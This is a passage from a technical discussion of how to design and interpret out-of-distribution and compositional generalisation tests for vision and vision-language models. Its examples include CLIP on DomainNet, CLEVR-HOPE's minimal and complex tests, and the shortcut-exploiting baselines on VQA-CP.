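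On OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules, the model's average precision was 34.4 with a random split and 27.2 when the test molecules had chemical skeletons absent from training. Many skeletons occur in only one molecule, so the random split's test set also contained many skeletons absent from training. New skeletons therefore probably lower average precision by more than 7.2 points.

Another reason all these gaps are slight underestimates is that Koh and colleagues chose the models' settings based on OOD scores and reused those settings for the ID comparisons.

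### One test set and several training sets

A designer who controls the training data can change it while keeping the test set the same. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* to test whether CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object, a question the LAION studies left open.

They used DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. For a given style, such as sketches, the test set always contained the same 15 kinds of object, including axes, bananas and penguins. The model had to choose among all 345 names. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on several mixtures of about the same size:

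- **Photographs only:** Every kind of object occurs, but almost only in photographs. This is the lower bound.
- **Style left out:** The photographs, plus all the other styles.
- **Style partly seen:** The same, plus sketches of the 330 kinds of object that are not in the test.
- **Upper bound:** The same again, plus sketches of the 15 test kinds.

The mixture with a partly seen style is the held-out combination proper, since the model has trained on sketches and on penguins but never on a sketch of a penguin. These are the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

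| Training mixture | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Style left out | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Style partly seen | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Upper bound | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Difficulty is the same down each column because every model has the same test set. The bounds show why a designer should treat two low scores differently. With the style partly seen, CLIP got 12.7% of infographics and 1.7% of doodles right. Infographics are hard for this kind of model. It reached only 18.8% even after training on the same kinds of images it was tested on, so the missing combination lowered its score by about 6 points. Doodles are easier, at 51.5% after the same kind of training, so the missing combination accounts for almost all of that failure.

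For sketches, the score was 16.2 points lower when the combination was missing from training (28.1 against 44.3). Surprisingly, CLIP did no better after training on sketches of 330 other objects than after training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. Every training sketch showed one of those 330 objects, and all 330 names were among the possible answers in the test. CLIP could therefore have learned that sketches never show penguins, for example, and picked one of the 330 names instead.

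To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches in training with ImageNet-Sketch sketches of objects that are not among the 345 names. The model still learned what sketches look like, but linking sketches to those objects could no longer cause wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. In the same experiment without the other drawn styles, it rose from 19.2% to 27.1%.

The replacement sketches came from a different source, so they might also have been better teaching material. Kempf and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing both kinds of sketch and gradually removing the objects whose names were offered. Accuracy rose as they did so, which fits the shortcut explanation well but doesn't show how much of the 8.8 points the shortcut accounts for.

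The claim that partial exposure did harm is less certain. The difference between 30.1% and 28.1% is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.8 points). With a larger set of captioned photographs, CC12M, partial exposure did slightly better (51.7% against 51.2%), perhaps because that set already contains many sketches. The safer conclusion is that sketches of the wrong objects gave little or no help, although most people would expect them to help.

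CLIP covered 35% of the 24.8-point range between the lower and upper bounds with the original sketches and 70% with the replacements. So a model can look weak or fairly capable on the same split, with the same withheld combination, depending on which other answers the test offers. A filtered CLEVR set carries a similar risk, because its training data contains no rubber cylinders.

The upper bound depends on the mixture of styles in the training set and on how many examples of the withheld kind it includes, so a paper should report both. When Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP on photographs and sketches of all the objects, without the other styles, it reached 50.3%, above the 44.3% in the table. The total size of the training set was fixed, so adding other styles probably left room for fewer sketches. Accuracy on the withheld sketches also rose roughly in line with the number of them included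 in training.

### What else differs in CLEVR-HOPE's complex tests

The complex tests in CLEVR-HOPE use a train-to-train comparison. The ID test is a general sample from the same source as the training data, with 120,000 questions about 13,000 images. The OOD test has 15,000 questions about 15,000 other images. In every OOD item, the image contains the withheld pair and the question names it. The ID test has no equivalent requirement for any familiar pair. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues do not examine how this difference affects difficulty, so the analysis that follows is not theirs. It relies on their description of the data and on CLEVR's question generator.

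An OOD question about rubber cylinders always describes something by both material and shape. An ID question may do so, but it may also be "How many red things are there?" Questions with several descriptions have more chances to mention the pair, so the OOD filter favours them. Suppose each description names the withheld pair with a probability of 1 in 12, the rate for random descriptions in CLEVR's generator. A question with k descriptions then passes the OOD filter with probability

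$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^k$$

The OOD test contains 8% of questions with one description and 29% of those with four. If questions with one, two, three and four descriptions were equally common to begin with, they would average 3.0 descriptions in the OOD test and 2.4 in the ID test. More descriptions usually mean more steps of reasoning.

The answers also differ. Every OOD scene contains a rubber cylinder, so the answer to "Are there any rubber cylinders?" is always "yes", and the answer to a question that counts them is never zero. A question about a property of the rubber cylinder can ask only for its colour or size, since the question already gives the material and shape. Colour has eight answers and size has two, so guessing succeeds more often on size questions. The OOD scenes may also contain more objects, since filtering out crowded scenes would leave fewer objects in the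 in-distribution scenes.

Longer questions and fuller scenes should lower the OOD score, while a precise description might raise it by making the right object easier to find. A random description has a 1 in 36 chance of naming a cyan cylinder, and a question with four descriptions is 3.8 times as likely to pass the filter as a question with one. For a rubber cylinder the ratio is 3.5, so the bias towards long questions is about the same for both. Yet in the published results the average gap was less than a point for pairs of colour and shape, against 8 to 9 points for pairs like rubber cylinder. Question length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gaps, unless something else in the colour questions cancels its effect. Crowded scenes remain a possible cause, because the bias towards them is stronger for pairs with few possible combinations.

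A closer control would force a familiar pair into the ID test in the same way. To match the rubber cylinder test, every ID scene could contain at least one metal cylinder and every question could include "metal cylinder", with no rubber cylinders in either. CLEVR-HOPE's single-object tests already match their questions in roughly this way. Metal cylinders might be unusually easy or hard, so it would be better to repeat the test with each of the five familiar pairs of material and shape and average the results.

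CLEVR-HOPE already contains most of the material for a closer ID control. Its held-out pairs include metal cylinder, metal cube, rubber cube and rubber sphere, and each has its own OOD test in which that pair always occurs. A model trained without rubber cylinders has seen all four pairs, so a designer can delete every item that shows or names a rubber cylinder from those tests and use the rest as the ID control. If all kinds of object are equally common, about a third of the scenes would remain, or roughly 5,000 for each pair before the questions are filtered. These scenes would average 6.0 objects, closer to the OOD test's 7.0 than the current ID test's 5.6, and the designer could weight the items to remove the remaining difference. Since the dataset reuses images, the designer must also delete any that the model trained on.

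With newly generated data, the designer can pair each OOD item with an in-distribution item that matches it almost exactly. The designer takes an OOD scene, changes its rubber cylinders to metal, renders it again from the same camera position, rewords the question to match and runs the program to get the new answer. Some questions will no longer make sense, for example because two objects now fit a description that should pick out one, and the designer has to remove both versions of these.

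This control still leaves the possibility that rubber cylinders are harder to recognise than metal ones, for instance because matte surfaces show less of an object's outline in dim light. A reference model can measure that. It would train on the same amount of CLEVR data with rubber cylinders left in, then take both tests. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the main model gets 84 on the familiar pairs and 74 on rubber cylinders, while the reference model gets 85 and 82. The effect of withholding the pair is then

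$$(84 - 74) - (85 - 82) = 7 \text{ points}$$

The other 3 points are a difference in difficulty that the reference model shares.

Training a separate reference model for each of the 29 pairs would double the amount of training, but a single model trained on unfiltered CLEVR data can be the reference for all of them, because its training data includes every pair. The models that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained could also be references for one another. For example, a model trained without purple spheres has trained on every kind of rubber cylinder, so it could be the reference for a model trained without rubber cylinders. Either way, the designer has to make sure that the reference model wasn't trained on any of the test images.

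### When harder questions are themselves the shift

The split into difficulty and shift assumes that a hard item is hard for every model to a similar degree. But a model may do badly on hard items partly because it trained only on easy ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured this with six sets of test questions for language models. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models, using a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

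$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is 2 units higher.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. They compared each result with the model's score before fine-tuning. The gains were largest on bins close in difficulty to the training bin and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when it was large, accuracy sometimes fell below the starting score. On one dataset, BBH, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. The pattern was broadly the same for seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with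 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones, even for hard tests. Kordi and colleagues suggest that such studies relied on human ratings of difficulty, which correlate poorly with difficulty for models. In their own data, the strongest correlation between difficulty for models and any human-based measure was 0.56, for answer length on a set of mathematics problems. Some of their training sets are also small. A bin of the science dataset ARC has only 117 questions, which may be too few to teach a model much, and ARC showed almost no gains at any distance.

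Differences in difficulty can still distort the shift term. Suppose the rubber cylinder test has longer questions and fuller scenes than most of the training data. If the reference model's training set includes many items of that kind, it covers both the missing pair and the harder format, while the main model's covers neither. The difference between the models' scores would then include the effect of unfamiliar difficulty, and the designer would wrongly attribute all of it to the missing pair. To prevent this, the reference model's training set should have the same mix of scene sizes and question lengths as the main model's, and differ only in containing rubber cylinders.

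Sometimes difficulty is what the designer wants to test, as when a model trains on short problems and has to solve long ones. Controlling for difficulty would then remove part of the effect. When the test holds out a pair of attributes, such as rubber and cylinder, differences in difficulty are a confound, and the designer can use the Rasch model to pick in-distribution and out-of-distribution items of equal difficulty. The difficulty estimates should come from models that trained on the pair. If they came from models that had never seen a rubber cylinder, questions about rubber cylinders would look difficult because the pair was missing from training, and matching them with equally difficult familiar questions would hide the gap that the test is meant to measure.

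## Minimal and complex test sets

A good ID control shows how much accuracy a model loses on rubber cylinders, but not which part of the task it gets wrong. For example, to answer "What size is the red thing behind the rubber cylinder?" about a scene of eight objects, the model has to recognise that one of them is both rubber and a cylinder, look behind it, pick out the red object and judge its size. If it answers wrongly, it may have failed to recognise the rubber cylinder, or it may have recognised it but been confused by the other objects or made a mistake in another step. A single OOD set of such questions gives the same low score either way.

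CLEVR-HOPE therefore includes minimal tests alongside its complex ones. The minimal tests remove the other objects and the reasoning, so the model only has to recognise the pair.

### Four images, one match

A typical minimal question, asked about an image with one object, is "Are any rubber cylinders visible?" Berlot-Attwell and colleagues made the OOD items in groups of four. A group for the rubber cylinder split could look like this:

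| Object in the image | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Small red rubber cylinder | Yes |
| Small red metal cylinder | No |
| Small red rubber cube | No |
| Small red metal cube | No |

Within a group, the wording, the lighting, the object's position and its other attributes stay the same. If a model's answer changes from one image to the next, the change in material or shape must have caused it. A model that picks out a scene's only cylinder without checking its material gets the metal cylinder wrong, and a model that ignores shape gets the rubber cube wrong.

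In three of the four items, the object is a familiar combination and only the phrase "rubber cylinder" is new. In the fourth, the picture is also new.

The minimal ID set has the same design but asks about the other five pairs of material and shape. Some of its groups would have included a rubber cylinder as one of the non-matching objects, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues deleted those items.

### What 80% accuracy can mean

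In 2023, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained LXMERT models from scratch without rubber cylinders. The models averaged 80.4% on the minimal OOD set for that pair, but a model that always answers "no" would score 75%, because only one image in four matches.

Write h for the share of matching objects to which a model answers "yes", and c for the share of non-matching objects to which it answers "no". Then

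$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{4}h + \tfrac{3}{4}c, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + c)$$

If the model never answers "yes" for a non-matching object, c is 1, and an accuracy of 80% means that h is 0.2, so the model recognises one rubber cylinder in five. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of item equal weight, would be 60%, compared with 50% for always answering "no".

An accuracy of 80% can also describe a very different model. If h is 1, so that the model recognises every rubber cylinder, then c is 73% and balanced accuracy is 87%. The published tables give only overall accuracy, so they leave open where LXMERT falls between these extremes. The table below works out the scores for some simple rules, together with the share of groups in which all four answers are right:

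| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Groups fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| "Yes" to any cylinder | 75% | 83% | 0% |
| "Yes" to any rubber object | 75% | 83% | 0% |
| "Yes" to one rubber cylinder in five, otherwise "no" | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| The correct rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy penalises a model that always answers "no", but it gives too high a score to a model that looks only at shape. Counting a group as correct only if every answer in it is right is stricter, and gives a score of zero to any rule that ignores an attribute. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) uses a similar score for vision-language models. It pairs yes/no questions that differ in one detail and have opposite answers, and counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. The simplest solution is to report the "yes" rate separately for each of the four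 kinds of object, because that also shows which mistake the model makes.

Another option is to replace yes/no questions with multiple-choice ones. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, gives models three options, which avoids some models' tendency to answer "yes". For rubber cylinders, a designer could show the object and offer the four names from the group. But three of those names would come from training, and a model may choose them for that reason alone.

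The base rate also differs between the ID and OOD sets. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues deleted only items with the answer "no" from the ID set, so always answering "no" scores between 66% and 75% there, depending on the pair. The effect is largest when the held-out pair combines size and material. Those attributes have only four combinations, so every ID group contains the withheld combination, and deleting it leaves one match in every three items. A model that always said "no" would then score about 8 points higher on the OOD set than on the ID set, which would look like better performance on the unfamiliar pair.

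Something similar happened, for a different reason, when LXMERT was trained from scratch on only 25,000 examples. It scored 38.6% on the minimal ID set for rubber cylinder and 48.5% on the OOD set. The OOD score is 10 points higher, but both scores are far below what a model could get by always answering "no". A gap on a minimal set means little unless the ID score is well above its base rate.

### Reading the two gaps together

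With a gap from each kind of test, there are four possible results:

| Minimal gap | Complex gap | What the result supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model recognises the new pair and can reason about it | Poor ID scores, which leave little accuracy to lose |
| Yes | No | The model recognises the pair unreliably, but the complex questions don't depend on it | Single-object images or yes/no questions that are strange to the model |
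| No | Yes | The model recognises the pair alone but can't use it in a crowded scene or a long question | A complex OOD set that is harder than its ID control |
| Yes | Yes | The model already fails at recognition | A separate reasoning problem as well, which the gaps can't reveal |

The 2023 results for LXMERT trained from scratch on 560,000 examples contain three of these patterns. The accuracies are in per cent:

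| Held-out pair | Minimal ID | Minimal OOD | Complex ID | Complex OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan cylinder | 100.0 | 99.8 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| Small sphere | 97.4 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 89.8 |
| Rubber cylinder | 99.9 | 80.4 | 96.3 | 85.1 |

Cyan cylinders show no clear gap on either test. For small spheres, the gap is 1.5 points on the minimal test, which is within the variation between runs, and 6 points on the complex test, so the problem seems to arise only in fuller scenes or longer questions. Rubber cylinders show a large gap on both tests. None of the 29 pairs has a clear gap only on the minimal test.

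Averaged over all the pairs, LXMERT's gap levelled off at 6 to 8 points on the minimal sets and 5 to 6 points on the complex ones. The gap was present even with one object in view and one thing to check, which suggests that much of the failure lies in recognising the new pair. If reasoning or clutter had been the main obstacle, the gap should have been small on the minimal sets and large on the complex ones.

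Comparing the sizes of the gaps is riskier because the minimal questions have two possible answers and the complex ones have 28. Three quarters of the minimal OOD items also show a familiar object, whereas every complex OOD scene contains the held-out pair. If LXMERT's errors on the minimal OOD sets were all missed matches, a gap of 6 points would mean it missed about a quarter of the matching objects. Some of these misses may not show up on the complex questions, because a model can answer many of those questions without noticing both attributes.

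### Why a gap can widen as a model improves

Tensor-NMN, the other model that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested, turns each question into a sequence of steps and builds a network from small modules, one for each step. They ran it on only six held-out pairs. Its complex gap levelled off as LXMERT's did, but its minimal gap kept widening. These are averages over the six pairs, in per cent:

| Training examples | Minimal ID | Minimal OOD | Gap |
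|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| 300,000 | 75.5 | 68.7 | −6.9 |
| 400,000 | 94.2 | 85.9 | −8.3 |
| 560,000 | 99.9 | 89.6 | −10.4 |

Between 200,000 and 560,000 examples, Tensor-NMN's average accuracy rose by 35 points on unfamiliar pairs (OOD) and by 43 points on familiar pairs (ID), so the gap widened. The gap was small at 200,000 examples because the model had barely learned the task. By 560,000 examples, its accuracy on familiar pairs was almost perfect, but for "large rubber" it scored 77.0% on the OOD set, hardly better than always answering "no".

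LXMERT trained from scratch got worse on rubber cylinders when the training set grew from 200,000 to 560,000 examples. Its accuracy on the minimal OOD set fell from 91.9% to 80.4%, while its minimal ID accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.9%. The model may have learned more firmly from the more varied data that cylinders are always metal. This is a guess, since there were only three runs for each pair, but separate "yes" rates for the four kinds of object would help to test it. A model that had learned this rule would answer "no" for rubber cylinders and make few other mistakes.

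### Is one object an unfamiliar scene?

CLEVR scenes contain at least three objects, so no training image looks like a minimal image. The minimal test combines a new pair with a nearly empty scene, and the errors might come from the empty scene rather than the new pair.

The minimal ID set addresses much of this concern, because its images are just as empty. LXMERT trained on 560,000 examples scored 99.9% on it with rubber cylinders held out, so emptiness alone doesn't confuse the model. But emptiness may still interact with novelty. An odd scene may make no difference when the model is sure what a metal cylinder looks like, yet cause an error when it is less sure about a rubber one. An ID score near 100% can't reveal such a small disturbance.

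A test that looks easier to a person can be harder for a model. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 pictures of 50 coloured letter shapes. The model had to say whether a target, such as a blue H, was present, and training pictures contained either one target or none. They trained it on six targets and tested it on ten others. A version that answered directly was almost perfect when there was one target, but didn't generalise to pictures with several, where the search should have been easier. A version that first listed the objects one at a time, with their positions, colours and shapes, did generalise.

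The ten test targets were never targets in training, but they did appear among the other objects. For example, blue F is one of the ten, and a training example printed by Haputhanthri and colleagues includes several blue Fs that are not targets. The near-perfect score with one target is therefore weaker evidence of systematicity than a similar score on CLEVR-HOPE would be. The failure with more targets still shows that the direct model had learned something narrower than visual search.

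A designer can avoid the problem by staying within the range of scenes the model was trained on. For example, the minimal image could show a rubber cylinder beside two metal cubes or spheres, which share neither attribute with it, with the question unchanged. The ID version would need the same change. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing models on visual puzzles in grids, gives each of these factors its own split. One split tests new combinations of familiar transformations. Another trains on grids with one or two objects and tests on grids with three or four, while holding grid size and object complexity constant.

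Extra objects can lower accuracy even when nothing about them is new. Chodavarapu drew scenes of one to five flat coloured shapes and asked the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a given colour was present. Its error rate rose from 6% with one object to 42% with five, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The questions didn't require the model to connect a colour with a shape, so the result reflects clutter alone, though it comes from one model and 50 scenes for each number of objects. A fall in accuracy from a minimal set to a complex one is therefore not evidence of weak systematicity, which is measured by the gap between ID and OOD scores within each set.

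The appearance of the extra objects may matter as well as their number. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes earlier work by Campbell and colleagues in which vision-language models described scenes less accurately as the number of objects, or of groups of objects with shared features, increased. In a test of rubber cylinders, the designer should also match the ID and OOD scenes on the numbers of other rubber objects and other cylinders.

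### Varying complexity with newer models

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) points out that many controlled datasets for testing new combinations show a single object. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) used CLEVR's image generator to make tests with one object, two objects, and two objects in a left-right relation. They added cones to the usual three shapes, making 32 combinations with the eight colours, and withheld some of these from fine-tuning.

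They fine-tuned CLIP and two other models: ViLT, which processes an image and a caption together, and Diffusion Classifier, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to judge which caption fits best. Each entry gives the accuracy on familiar combinations and then on withheld ones, in per cent:

| Test | Answer options | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 32 | 95.6, 91.2 | 94.7, 77.2 | 97.2, 99.5 |
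| Two objects, options from one split | 3 | 90.4, 80.2 | 99.9, 99.3 | 83.2, 72.8 |
| Two objects, options from any split | 5 | 75.4, 23.4 | 99.9, 83.5 | 51.9, 73.0 |
| Left-right relation, options from any split | 5 | 72.2, 34.8 | Near chance | 34.7, 38.3 |

CLIP's gap seems to depend on the answer options as well as the number of objects. It was 4 points with one object, 10 points with two objects and three options whose names all came from the same split, and 52 points with two objects and five options. With five options, a model could choose a name it had learned in fine-tuning, and two of the wrong options swapped the colours and shapes of the objects in the picture. Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on the withheld combinations in the five-option test from 34.3% to 23.4% (guessing gives 20%).

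ViLT lost 17.5 points on single objects but less than one point on two objects with three options, a pattern that never appeared clearly in CLEVR-HOPE. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the shorter list of names helped it on the two-object test. To compare a minimal test with a complex one, a designer therefore has to keep the number and type of answer options the same.

A more direct way to locate a failure is to test the parts and the whole on the same question. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that require comparing, adding or subtracting two counts from a CLEVR scene. The model first had to read the counts from the image, then compute the answer from the correct counts without the image, and separately answer the whole question from the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both parts right for 17,916 of 33,723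 questions, but got 54% of those wrong when it had to answer the whole question. Molmo2 got 58% of such questions wrong.

These failures involve no held-out combination, and training removes many of them. After fine-tuning on answers alone, Qwen2.5-VL's direct accuracy on the CLEVR questions rose from 37.5% to 93.7%. The useful lesson for held-out tests is to compare the parts and the whole on each question. On a set of chart questions, the same model read the values correctly 81.1% of the time, computed correctly 86.8% of the time and gave the correct answer directly 63.5% of the time. Given only those averages, it could have managed both parts but failed the whole on anywhere from 4.4% to 36.5% of questions. Checking question by question gave 14.7%.

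CLEVR-HOPE's minimal and complex items aren't matched in pairs, so they allow only a comparison of averages. A designer could fix this by making each minimal item from a complex scene, rendering the scene's rubber cylinder alone with the same size, colour, position and lighting.

The minimal test isolates perception by removing the need to reason. Kapl and colleagues did the reverse in their study of textured scenes with three to six objects. They trained an "oracle", a question-answering model that receives a list of every object's true properties instead of the image. On familiar combinations, a sufficiently large oracle was almost perfect. On withheld combinations, its accuracy stayed near 100% when the training set covered 80% of all possible objects, but barely reached 80% when training covered only 20%. Because the oracle was given the correct properties, some of this loss must have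 arisen after recognition.

Kapl and colleagues also tested whether a different image representation would help. They compared DINOv2, which represents an image as 256 vectors for small patches, with an object-centric version that condenses these into seven vectors, ideally one for each object and one for the background. With a small question-answering model on top, the object-centric version scored 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points higher on withheld combinations when training covered 80%, 40% and 20% of the objects. With a larger model, the differences were −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1 points. At 20% coverage, both versions scored about 55% with the larger model, well below the oracle, so neither representation made up for the missing variety in training.

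## When methods exploit the way a split was built

Even a split that withholds the right cases and has a fair ID control can give misleading scores if researchers design their methods around how it was built. This happened with VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors), which became the standard OOD test for models that answer questions about photographs.

### How VQA-CP reversed the answers

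VQA-CP reuses data from an existing benchmark, VQA v2, in which people wrote the questions and answers. Some answers are far more common than others, and models learn this. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that models tended to answer "2" to any question starting with "How many" and "white" to "What color is", whatever the photograph showed. This habit raises a model's score on a random split.

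Agrawal and colleagues therefore divided the data differently:

1. They grouped questions that had the same type (the same first few words) and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if the answer to both is "white".
2. They put each group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set.
3. They chose training groups that covered as many as possible of the words in the test groups, and gave about a third of the data to the test set.

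Each test group is therefore a held-out pair of a question type and an answer, but 99% of the distinct words in the test questions also occur in training.

MCB, which won a 2016 competition on visual question answering, had an accuracy of 59.7% on the usual split of VQA v2 and 36.3% on VQA-CP. On yes/no questions, its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

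A score below chance means the model learned patterns from the training data that led it to the wrong answers. If nearly all the "yes" answers to questions starting with "Is there a" go into training, nearly all the test answers to such questions must be "no". Following the training pattern then usually gives the wrong answer, so a model can usually be right by doing the opposite. For questions with many possible answers the reversal is less exact, but the most common training answers still tend to be rare in the test.

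### Three practices that undermined the test

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) examined published methods for VQA-CP and objected to three common practices.

Many visual question answering methods trained an extra model on the question alone, and used it to discourage the main model from giving the answer the question suggested. Because most test answers contradict what the question suggests, this raises the score even if the main model relies no more on the photograph. One method even used the question-type labels from which Agrawal and colleagues had built the split. Such methods would fail or need a lot of rework if the bias came from somewhere else, such as the objects in the photograph.

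**Choosing settings on the OOD test set.** VQA-CP has no official validation set, so nearly everyone tuned on the test set. The settings that suit the reversal get the best scores there, so a method can come to depend on the reversal without anyone intending it.

**Measuring ID accuracy on a different model.** Researchers usually checked ID accuracy by training a second copy of their model on VQA v2. VQA v2 pairs each question with two photographs that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common and a method that reverses the common answer has little to reverse. The second copy can therefore have good ID accuracy even if the method badly reduced the ID accuracy of the copy tested on the OOD split.

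### Baselines with no practical use

Teney and colleagues built deliberately useless methods to find out how much these practices could inflate a score. They tested each on the OOD test set and on 8,000 items held out at random from VQA-CP's training data.

The simplest method matches the start of the question to one of 65 types, counts how often each answer occurred with that type in training, and draws an answer at random with those frequencies. The inverted version replaces each count with 1 divided by the count. If a question type had 900 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers in training, the plain version answers "yes" 90% of the time and the inverted version answers "no" 90% of the time. Answers that were very rare in training are left out, since inversion would give them very large weights. Neither version uses the photograph or the rest of the question.

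Another method takes a normally trained model, BUTD, throws away its top answer and gives its second choice instead. The last one trains BUTD on extra copies of the questions paired with random photographs, and penalises it for giving the right answer to those. These are the accuracies from 2020, in per cent:

| Method | Held-out training data: yes/no | Number | Other | OOD test: yes/no | Number | Other |
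|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 70.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random guessing, inverted | 55.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| BUTD | 79.5 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| BUTD, top answer masked | 44.1 | 25.0 | 20.9 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| BUTD, random photographs | 64.2 | 34.4 | 50.5 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

On yes/no and number questions, inverted guessing beat all nine published methods in the comparison. It got almost none of the other questions right, because they have more than a thousand possible answers.

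Masking the top answer raised BUTD's yes/no accuracy on the OOD test from 43% to 82%, and lowered it on the held-out training data from 79% to 44%. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, even though rejecting "yes" should leave only "no". This is probably because the scoring gives credit for answers that only some of the ten annotators gave, so "yes" and "no" can both count as right for the same question.

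With random photographs, BUTD reached 55.4% on the whole OOD test, compared with 52.0% for the best published method, but its accuracy on the held-out training data fell by 10.5 points. When Teney and colleagues retrained it on VQA v2, which is the usual check, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, so that check would have missed most of the loss.

A researcher could score even higher by combining the tricks, since a simple classifier can identify the kind of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy. The published scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. Using inverted guessing on the first two kinds and plain BUTD on the rest would therefore score about 56%, without improving how the model handles photographs.

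Progress looks more modest on the other questions. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on those questions alone, the best version of the random-photograph method gained 2.0 points on the OOD test and lost 2.3 points on the held-out training data.

### What Teney and colleagues recommended

Their main recommendation is to score the same trained model on both distributions, using a random sample of the VQA-CP training data for the ID score. They also advise researchers to focus on the other questions, where guessing hardly works, and to tune the baselines as carefully as the new method. New benchmarks should include several kinds of shift at several strengths, from none to extreme, so that a trick that works on one of them doesn't raise every score.

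Two methods may also have gained information about the test from records of where people had looked in the photographs. These records existed for only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions were distributed more like the test answers than the other training answers were.

VQA-CP can still be informative about models that nobody adapted to it. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports that the transformer models it tested dropped by at least 22% between VQA v2 and VQA-CP, even after pretraining on varied data. Such a drop is evidence that the models rely on common answers, because they were not designed to handle the reversal.

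### What later benchmarks changed

Three later benchmarks let researchers score one trained model on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, which leaves the training data unchanged and sorts the test questions by how common the answer is in its context. For example, "red" is a common answer about the colour of a rose but a rare one about a violet. Researchers can adjust the threshold below which an answer counts as rare and plot accuracy against the size of the shift.

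In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used a program to search the VQA v2 training data for shortcuts, which were simple rules combining words and objects. One such rule is to answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph shows a racket. Their benchmark, VQA-CE, scores models separately on the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. One of these questions asks about a sports field in the background of a photograph that shows a racket, and the correct answer is soccer.

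*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, which has one training set, one ID test and nine OOD tests. Each OOD test targets a different shortcut, based on question types, keywords, objects or combinations of these.

All three groups tested Learned-Mixin, a method that had done well on VQA-CP. During training it combines the model's answer with the usual answers for that type of question, and at test time it drops the second part. The table shows BUTD's accuracy without and with Learned-Mixin, in per cent:

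| Benchmark | Unfamiliar cases | Familiar cases |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.7, then 52.1 | Not measured on the same model |
| GQA-OOD | 42.1, then 32.2 | 49.1, then 35.9 |
| VQA-CE | 33.9, then 34.3 | 76.7, then 73.1 |
| VQA-VS (average of nine tests) | 46.8, then 45.9 | 65.2, then 56.9 |

The 12-point gain on VQA-CP disappeared on the other benchmarks, and accuracy on familiar cases fell on all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because Kervadec and colleagues left out a penalty term that made the method worse on their data. Similarly, the random-photograph method gained about 16 points on VQA-CP but only half a point on VQA-CE's hard questions.

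GQA-OOD and VQA-VS are also built in a known way. They define unfamiliar cases by rare answers, so a method could target those cases by avoiding common answers. But the same trained model also answers the familiar questions, so this would lower its accuracy on them, and the drop would appear in the table.

### Old habits and new templates in 2025

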